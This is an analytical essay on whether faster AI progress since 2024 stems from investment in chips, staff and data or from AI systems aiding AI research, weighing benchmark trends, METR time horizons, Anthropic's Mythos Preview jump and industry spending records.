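# Is AI Progress Speeding Up Because of AI or Because of Investment? Separating Labour, Computing Power and Algorithms

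## What it means to say that investment or AI caused the speed-up

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies build the most capable ones. Since 2024 these models have improved faster than before, and at some companies the pace rose again from late 2025. One explanation is that more investment has let companies spend more on chips, staff and data, which has made the models better. The other is that AI systems have become useful enough to help build their successors.

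The explanations are harder to pull apart than they sound, because both run through the same chain of causes.

### From money to capability and back

An AI company raises money from investors and customers and spends much of it on chips, staff and data. The chips supply computing power, or "compute", which engineers count in arithmetic operations. *Training compute* is the number of operations used to train one model. *Experiment compute* is the number used in the many other runs that researchers do to test ideas about how to train it, and it can be much larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Some experiments have to be large because, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in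 AI, points out, many ideas look good in small models and then fail in large ones.

"Inference" means running a finished model rather than training it. Most people encounter it when a chatbot answers them, but companies also run models internally to write code and analyse experiments. The computing power for that internal work is *inference compute for research*.

*Research effort* is the combination of human researchers, AI labour and experiment compute used to find better algorithms. This effort raises *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches the old result with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The training compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026,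 or roughly a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency every year. Better data also counts towards algorithmic efficiency, because a model trained on cleaner or better-chosen text needs less compute to reach the same capability.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It measures gains from more compute and from better algorithms on one scale, so doubling training compute counts the same as halving the compute needed for a given result.

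Effective compute is an input, so capability needs its own measure. A single test stops being informative once models score close to full marks, which Epoch AI says happens within one to three years. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) therefore places many benchmarks on one scale to give each model a single score. Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Anthropic computes its own version, the *AECI*, which adds the company's internal benchmarks and covers models it has not released. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, instead measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

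Better models then help produce the next ones in two ways. First, they attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips, staff and data. Cunningham and colleagues observe that outside investment still finances most of what AI companies spend, so this loop depends more on what investors expect of future models than on present revenue. Second, models that can write code and interpret results add to research labour, which helps improve the algorithms behind the next model.

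### Fast progress and faster progress

The factors that drive AI progress can be quite different from those that made it speed up.

Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 6-fold, both within the range of published estimates. Effective compute then grows 4.5 × 6 = 27-fold a year. This is very fast, but the rate is constant, so it is not an acceleration. Capability scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute. The slope that Cunningham and colleagues use implies about 15 ECI points for every tenfold increase. Growing 27-fold every year therefore adds the same number of points each year, and a chart of scores against time is a straight line. An *acceleration* is a rise in the rate of progress, which bends the line upward and requires a change in at least one of the two growth rates.

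| Hypothetical case | Training compute, growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Pace relative to the steady case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 4.5× | 6× | 27× | 1.00 |
| Training compute grows faster | 9× | 6× | 54× | 1.21 |
| Algorithms improve faster | 4.5× | 12× | 54× | 1.21 |
| Compute slows, algorithms improve faster | 3× | 12× | 36× | 1.09 |
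| Algorithms alone double the pace | 4.5× | 162× | 729× | 2.00 |

The last column compares logarithms because they track capability scores. In the steady case, training compute supplies about 46% of the progress on that scale and algorithms 54%, but neither causes a speed-up because there is none. In the third case, training compute still supplies 38% of all progress but none of the speed-up. Showing that chips account for nearly half of AI progress therefore doesn't show that they explain why it got faster. Doubling the pace also takes much more than doubling one of the yearly multiples. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 162-fold a year to double the pace.

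Specialists can also misread such definitions. METR's forecasting exercise *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a "3X acceleration of progress" in terms of the pace of growth in effective compute, but reported signs that some participants had understood it differently. Tripling the pace in the steady case above would mean a rise of nearly 20,000-fold in a year (27 × 27 × 27), not 81-fold (3 × 27).

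A total can also accelerate while none of its parts do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd added up the revenue of leading AI companies and found that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold so far in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's, which could happen without either company growing faster. Similarly, a record of "the best model so far" can accelerate when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one, even if neither company's progress has sped up.

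### "Algorithmic" does not mean "made by AI"

If training compute kept growing at its old rate while capabilities sped up, the extra progress must have come through algorithmic efficiency. That would not show that AI caused the speed-up, because people also produce better algorithms, with the help of experiments that their employers pay for.

Epoch AI finds, for example, that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. At about that time, companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. AI labour can have contributed little to this speed-up, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code the company adopted before February 2025, when it launched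 its coding agent, Claude Code.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published figures showing how large such human-led gains could be. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported in December 2026 that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of error in the first and most general stage of training, but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan attributed this to reinforcement learning, which he said can raise capability a great deal without changing that loss. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these gains still required investment.

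The 2024 episode also shows that investment and AI are not the only possible causes of a speed-up. People can discover a productive method in a year when budgets grow no faster than usual. Steady growth in spending can also lead to a sudden speed-up. Ho suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 and became valuable only at the scale of GPT-4 and its successors. If so, years of even growth in compute would carry models past the scale at which a new method starts to work, and algorithmic efficiency would jump without any jump in spending.

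The boundary between compute and algorithms is blurred, partly because of data, which makes it hard to assign credit to either. Ho thinks that a large part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from better data, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Improvements bought from a data supplier then appear in the statistics as algorithmic gains.

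Scale also matters, because some methods improve efficiency more when more compute is used. In one experiment that Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design with a small amount of training compute and 26 times as efficient with thirty times that amount. This increase required no new invention, so a company that only bought more chips would have seen its measured algorithmic efficiency rise.

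The opposite error also occurs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points to the engineering needed to keep ever larger and faster collections of chips busy. If engineers succeed, the share of the chips' computing power that does useful work stays the same from year to year. An outsider then sees more compute and no algorithmic progress, even though making the added chips usable took considerable ingenuity.

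For the same reason, evidence about training compute can rule out only one version of the investment explanation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported in November 2026 that METR, which investigated Anthropic, was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the company's recent acceleration. But investment also pays for experiment compute, researchers, data and the chips on which AI agents run, and a surge in any of these could raise algorithmic efficiency even if training compute kept growing at its earlier rate.

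### Why both explanations can be true

An AI system that does research runs on chips that somebody has to pay for. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement, from the launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold over six months. That share must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI had the chips because it had the money, and it used them to run AI because the models had become good enough to be worth running. It would therefore be odd to ask whether AI or investment was responsible for the work those systems did.

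Investment and better AI can each be necessary for most of the same AI research labour. Suppose that over one year a company gives its AI researchers ten times as many chips, and better models get three times as much useful work out of each chip. The amount of AI research labour rises 30-fold. Without the added chips it would have risen 3-fold, so 90% of the final amount depended on the purchase. Without the better models it would have risen 10-fold, so two thirds depended on them. Both shares are correct, even though they add up to more than 100%. Logarithms would give a split that adds up to 100%, as they did for effective compute, but that split would not show what would have happened without one of the causes.

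It is better to frame the dispute as two hypothetical cases. In the first, a company has its actual budget, but its staff must use the AI tools of early 2025. In the second, the tools improve as they did, but spending keeps growing at its earlier rate. If most of the speed-up disappears in the first case, AI was a necessary cause, and if most of it disappears in the second, investment was. Both can be necessary causes. Over longer periods, the two are even harder to separate, because a model that AI helped to build earns revenue and attracts funding, and the company spends both on chips.

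### Assistance, autonomy and self-sustaining acceleration

"AI is speeding up AI research" can describe different situations. The mildest is assistance, where people decide what to do and AI does part of the work. The usual measure is *uplift*, how many times more work people get done with AI than without it. The number depends on what counts as work. A note by METR (2026) raises the possibility that AI speeds people up more than 20-fold on code that they would never otherwise have bothered to write, and that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as their normal code. At 5% of the value, 20 times as much code is worth no more than what they would normally have written in the same time. METR's survey of technical workers (2026) therefore separates uplift in speed from uplift in value.

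Uplift for people is also larger than the resulting speed-up of AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up of engineering makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The effect shrinks at each step because engineering is only part of the labour that research needs, labour is only one input to better algorithms (experiment compute is another), and better algorithms are only one source of progress (training compute is another). The METR note guesses that researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5-fold for research and development as a whole to run twice as fast.

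Economists describe such links with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, METR's guess implies that it is about 0.55, so 1% more work from researchers yields about 0.55% more research and development.

A further stage is AI that does research on its own. Epoch AI has drawn up a scale of automation from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported where Anthropic placed its own work on that scale in August 2026. Claude had reached the level at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises, in 26% of the company's AI research and development. It had not reached AL5 in any of it. Reaching AL5 matters because the parts of a process that have not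 sped up limit how fast the whole can go, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI cannot make the whole more than ten times as fast. Anthropic has already met a small version of this limit, when Claude produced code faster than its staff could review it.

*Self-sustaining acceleration*, a separate concept, is Cunningham and colleagues' term for AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. The definition holds those inputs constant rather than removing them, so a laboratory with a fixed staff and steadily improving tools could in principle qualify. A fully automated laboratory might not qualify if improvements became harder to find faster than its AI got better at finding them.

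The outcome here also depends on an elasticity. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% and the resulting better models help find further improvements. If the amount of new efficiency found per month then rises by more than 1%, successive doublings of efficiency might take 12 months, then 9, then 7. If it rises by less than 1%, they might take 12 months, then 16, then 21, and growth slows unless someone adds staff or chips. If a single improvement in AI tools doubled the pace of progress and left it there, AI would have caused a large acceleration, but not a self-sustaining one.

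Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for nearly all of these things. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase in the 2000s. In its loosest sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which Cunningham and colleagues think could apply to almost every technology in history. Others mean a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate progress, with or without people in it. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. By that definition, it says recursive self-improvement has not happened yet, while reporting in the same essay that AI already makes the company move much faster. "Intelligence explosion" is used just as loosely. Ho uses it for a rapid feedback loop between AI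 research and better AI, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time.

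## Trends in measured capabilities

Separating the causes of a speed-up requires knowing how large it was and when it began. Both the ECI and METR's time horizon began to rise faster during 2024. The trend in 2026 is less certain, partly because the tests are now too easy to measure the best models well.

### How the two measures work

The ECI uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing for comparing people who sat different exams. It estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every test, so that the gap between them predicts the score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak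 ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If a is 1 and the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the model answers correctly 50% of the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%.

Researchers can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

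To measure time horizons, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI system then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

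A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed far more often on some two-hour tasks than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest on some attempts. METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where regular doubling makes a straight line. If progress accelerates, the doubling time shortens and the line gets steeper.

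### The break in 2024

Scatter in scores can look like a change in trend, so Epoch AI tested for a real change using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted one straight line to the 17 results that had set a new record, then compared that with two lines meeting at whichever of 5,000 possible dates gave the smallest errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, but they still did better on two standard criteria that penalise extra complexity. The best date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an increase of 85% that Epoch rounds to 90%. For time horizons, Epoch found a 40% increase in October 2024.

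The size and date of the speed-up are much less certain than its existence. When Epoch repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data, its 90% range was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Progress was also unusually slow just before the break. In Epoch's data, the record rose by less than one point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so any later trend would look fast by comparison. Even so, the later gains were large. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored seven points above o1-preview, which came out three months earlier. At the old rate, that gain would have taken ten months.

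In 2026, Epoch tested which kind of curve best predicted later results on the ECI, time horizons, its mathematics index and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight kinds, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, using only the data available at successive points in time. It then measured each curve's error over the following six months. On the first three measures, the best predictor was one line for reasoning models and another for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. The results held up when Epoch corrected for companies now releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress.

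A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 results best. Epoch's explanation is that this test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not focused on in reinforcement learning. It adds that it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a bend in the trend. More productive researchers would presumably improve models fairly generally, whereas a new training method improves them mostly where companies apply it. If Epoch's explanation is right, the exception on WeirdML V2 therefore fits a new method better than a general rise in research productivity, although one test with a short history is weak evidence.

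A more basic objection concerns the vertical axis. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. METR's scale, for example, treats the step from one hour to two as equal to the step from eight hours to sixteen, but the two may not require equal gains in skill. This is a serious problem for claims of gradual acceleration, because smoothly stretching the scale can turn a straight line into a curve. It is less serious for claims of a sudden bend, because smooth stretching can't put a corner in a straight line. But 17 data points are too few to distinguish a corner from a gentle curve with much confidence, and Epoch found that several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well.

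### Why METR's doubling time keeps changing

METR reported in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. It later gave doubling times of about 4 months and then 3.6 months. These figures cover different periods and sets of tasks, so they do not necessarily show a steady acceleration.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. It then calculated doubling times on both collections:

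| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the oldest models' original scores |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With either collection of tasks, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves later, which is evidence of a real acceleration. But the choice of tasks also affects the result. For models since 2023, switching to the new collection shortened the measured doubling time by a fifth, although METR was mostly measuring the same models again. The switch lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates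 for the rest.

The figure of about 4 months is the 131 days in the table. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about 110 days, using a collection with new and harder tasks. This is longer than the 89 days METR had found for models since 2024. Because the tasks changed, the comparison doesn't show a slowdown, nor does it support a further speed-up among public models after 2024.

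### What the timing rules out

AI can have helped to build a model only if it existed while people were building that model. Among models released before April 2024, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 had the longest time horizon in METR's original results, at under nine minutes. With METR's newer tasks, the estimate fell to under four minutes. Models like this could help a programmer with a short piece of code, but they could not do much of the work of research. AI labour is therefore a poor explanation for the acceleration in 2024, both at Anthropic, where Claude wrote very little of the code at the time, and at other developers.

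Reasoning models and reinforcement learning are a better explanation, though the dates don't match perfectly. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, just after the end of Epoch's 90% range for the bend in the ECI. Part of the mismatch may come from Epoch's method, which fits two lines that have to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jump late in 2024, the closest fit is a steeper second line that begins earlier. Judging by Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet, reinforcement learning also seems to have begun improving some models before they wrote out long chains of reasoning. The October 2024 date for time horizons fits the arrival of reasoning models more closely.

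Investment still plays a part in this explanation. Epoch points out that within the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and used more computing power on each answer. A trend line can't separate the effects of these changes. But part of the rise in test scores came from running models for longer, which costs money for every answer.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January revision, argues that companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly because it began as a small part of training. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run only 9% larger if it starts at 1% of the operations, but 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. On this account, companies got a few years of unusually fast progress without raising total training compute any faster than before, and the pace should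 drop once reinforcement learning can no longer be expanded with so little extra compute.

The essay predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, possibly back to a doubling every 7 months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows that this had not happened by then. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or something else had begun to sustain the pace. That could be AI-assisted research, since the models available by 2026 were far more useful than GPT-4 had been, but it could also be larger budgets or further discoveries by people. Timing can't rule out AI as the main cause of a speed-up in 2026, as it can for one in 2024.

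### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. The accompanying technical report introduced the AECI, an index that covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic drew two lines through the scores of its own record-setting models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated the calculation with the lines meeting at each of the three previous models.

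The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 because the second line was fitted to very few models. When that line began at the model immediately before Mythos Preview, it joined just two points, so the ratio measured a single jump and could not show whether a new trend had begun. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and considered its choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

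Todd read the index as showing about six months of progress in two months. An outside conversion to Epoch's scale put Mythos Preview at about 161 points, roughly on trend, and Todd had heard that even this was slightly too high. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cited the same conversion as a reason for calm. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that both figures come from Anthropic's data, although they look like a disagreement between two indexes. The conversion only lets readers compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models.

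That comparison explains much of the disagreement. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 on Epoch's index and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, which put Anthropic about three months behind at the post-2024 rate of 15.5 points a year. If the best score had kept rising at that rate from Gemini 3 Pro, it would have reached about 160 by early April 2026, close to the estimate for Mythos Preview. When a company that was three months behind catches up, its own scores jump even if the best score across all companies keeps rising at the same rate.

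The second of Todd's four explanations, after catching up or chance, was an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as earlier models, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic had also used five times the training compute, the effect would have been big enough. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, which implies a gain of about 10 points, compared with about 8 from six months of progress at the post-2024 rate. But the evidence for this explanation is weak, because price is an uncertain guide to training compute. It also depends on the supply of chips and on what customers will pay.

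Todd's third explanation was that AI had begun to acquire general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting its own errors. A model that can manage a task of several weeks may already have most of what it needs for one of several months. Time horizons would then grow faster and faster even if research did not speed up. A reader objected that junior programmers who can complete a task of several weeks can't necessarily direct a project of several years. METR's November figure also counts against this explanation, at least for public models. If skills had been compounding, the doubling time should have kept falling, and it did not clearly do so.

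The fourth explanation was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast. The timing argument against this is weaker than it was for 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than five months before Mythos Preview, had a horizon of more than five hours on METR's January tasks, so capable assistants were available for at least part of the work. Todd still doubted the explanation, because the productivity gains that staff reported for earlier models seemed too small. Todd thought chance and a large training run were the most plausible of the four.

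Anthropic gave an explanation that Todd does not list. After interviewing the people involved, the company concluded that the identifiable gains came from specific advances in human research, made without significant help from the AI models of the time. It also noted that a bend in the trend leading up to Mythos Preview could at most reflect help from earlier models, since Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear only in its successors. When staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions, follow-up checks found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

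The interviews are the most direct evidence about the cause, but outsiders can do little to check them. Anthropic was judging its own model against a threshold in its own safety policy, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. It withheld the details of the research advance from the public, although it gave external reviewers more information. People may also find it hard to say how much an assistant contributed to an idea they developed over months. Still, the interviews are consistent with the small productivity gains reported, and together they make it unlikely that AI labour was the main cause of this jump.

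Later models offer another way to distinguish these explanations. After a catch-up, a single discovery or one unusually large training run, progress should return to its earlier rate from a higher level, whereas compounding skills or AI-assisted research should keep it fast. Checking this requires tests that can still measure the best models, and access to models that companies have not released.

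### Saturated tests and unreleased models

When tasks become too easy, scores on most benchmarks bunch together near full marks, but time horizons become erratic. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the test can't show where it would begin to fail, so the estimate can land almost anywhere above a certain level. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's central estimate was about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. Going from 8 to 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, or almost five months of progress at the November rate. A single task could therefore create or erase a lead as large as Mythos Preview's on the AECI.

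Estimates near the top of the test's range also depend more on how they are calculated. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. The mistake had made the trend look steeper than it was. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

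The 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, provides a partial check on the apparent surge in early 2026. It is shorter than the 50% horizon, so more of METR's tasks lie beyond it. Todd noted that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% but on it or slightly below at 80%. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* saw the same pattern across several recent models, and one suggested that noise had inflated the 50% figures. This makes the surge less convincing, at least on METR's tasks.

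Harder tasks raise the ceiling on scores, but the tests still leave out some kinds of work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check, which also makes it easy for companies to use similar tasks in reinforcement learning. Horizons also vary by subject, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter when a model must see and operate a computer screen. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on these. When AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful.

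In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If Naam is right, the benchmarks exaggerate how fast AI is becoming useful for research, and that usefulness matters most for a feedback loop. The measured acceleration would still hold, but only for the kinds of tasks that METR and Epoch can score.

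Unreleased models also distort the trend, because the public record depends on when companies release their models as well as on how fast they improve them. If a company cuts the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to two, its public record gains four extra months of progress even though its researchers worked no faster. If it holds back its best models instead, a real acceleration can stay hidden. METR's public record has further gaps because it doesn't measure every release. In the summer of 2026, METR still hadn't published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

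Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed Mythos Preview's capabilities, which fits a one-time jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a step up at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models do not fit that pattern. With them included, METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Continued steep progress is evidence against chance or a single large training run as the explanation, but it would look the same on a chart whether it came from AI-assisted research, a series of human discoveries or faster growth in experiment compute.

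## Records of spending, chips and staff

If investment made AI progress speed up, something that money buys should have begun to grow faster around when capabilities did, or a little earlier. Public records are good enough to check this for the industry as a whole. They are much less complete for single companies, which is a problem because the speed-up since late 2025 is clearest in Anthropic's models.

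### What investors and customers paid for

OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from large cloud companies and own very few themselves, so much of the investment first appears in those companies' capital spending, the money they put into data centres and other long-lived equipment. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts the total for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, a rise of 66%. Fortune's *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) reports that the same four could pass $700 billion in 2026, a rise of about 70%. With Oracle included, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* finds growth of 70% a year since March 2023. The growth rate has barely changed since then.

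Until recently the cloud companies could cover their capital spending with cash from their businesses. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that capital spending at the five companies was on course to exceed that cash in the third quarter of 2026. The companies are also borrowing heavily. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The AI companies plan data centres that cost far more than the companies earn, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that finance was unlikely to be the next constraint on compute growth.

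Anthropic also first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That was enough to pay for about two years of computing power at the rate it was then spending. The money came too late to explain a speed-up that had begun a year earlier.

Revenue is the one financial figure that has clearly accelerated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) grew 10-fold in 2025, then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Because Anthropic's own growth sped up, the acceleration is not just the effect Todd warned about, in which a total speeds up while each company grows at its usual rate. But customers pay for models that already exist, so a surge in revenue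 is mainly an effect of better models. It can help to produce later ones only after the company has spent it.

### Chips and their prices

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's data, puts growth in capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1.

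Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, found similar growth rates for the United States using a different method. They estimated spending by calculating how many hours of chip time the electricity used by AI data centres could power, then multiplying those hours by rental prices. The table shows their results alongside some company figures. The figures for OpenAI's computing power come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which converted OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity into H100-equivalents. The revenue estimates come from Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026).

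| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US spending on AI compute | $37bn | $90bn | $219bn | – | Korinek and McKelvey |
| US AI compute, H100-equivalents | 1.1m | 3.4m | 10.7m | – | Korinek and McKelvey |
| OpenAI's computing power at year end, H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1.74m | – | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | $0.43bn | – | – | almost $40bn a year (third quarter) | Epoch AI |
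| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at year end | $2.1bn | $6.5bn | $30bn | $105bn (August) | Epoch AI |

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending grew 2.4-fold in 2025 and computing power 3.1-fold, so a dollar bought about 30% more computing power than the year before. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) found that computing in the whole US economy grew over several decades almost entirely because operations became cheaper, while spending rose modestly. By contrast, higher spending supplied more than three quarters of the growth in US AI compute in 2025, measured on a logarithmic scale. Compute would therefore have grown far more slowly in recent years if investors had waited for better chips instead of choosing to spend more.

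Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, as AI companies competed for a limited supply. Dollar figures for 2026 therefore overstate how much extra computing power the companies obtained.

Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of what a chip can do for research. Running an AI agent depends heavily on how fast chips move data to and from memory and to one another. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing power grew 2.6-fold. A company could therefore have gained considerably more capacity for AI labour than a count of H100-equivalents shows.

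### Training compute and staff

The training compute of the largest language models historically grew 4- to 5-fold a year, but Epoch AI has had little data on the leading companies' models since early 2025. The available evidence shows no sign of faster growth. OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* explains that GPT-5 broke this pattern by using less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Kaplan has written that outsiders typically overestimate the training compute of Anthropic's models.

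Staff numbers have grown more slowly than computing power. Epoch's counts from media reports imply growth of about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic. Market-research firms put OpenAI's staff at about twice the number in the media reports, so the counts are too rough to show a change in the growth rate. Epoch's counts also include salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research.

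The gap between growth in computing power and growth in staff is too large to be a counting error. If OpenAI's computing power grows fourfold a year while its staff grows 1.7-fold, computing power per employee more than doubles annually. Each researcher could then run more experiments, even without help from AI.
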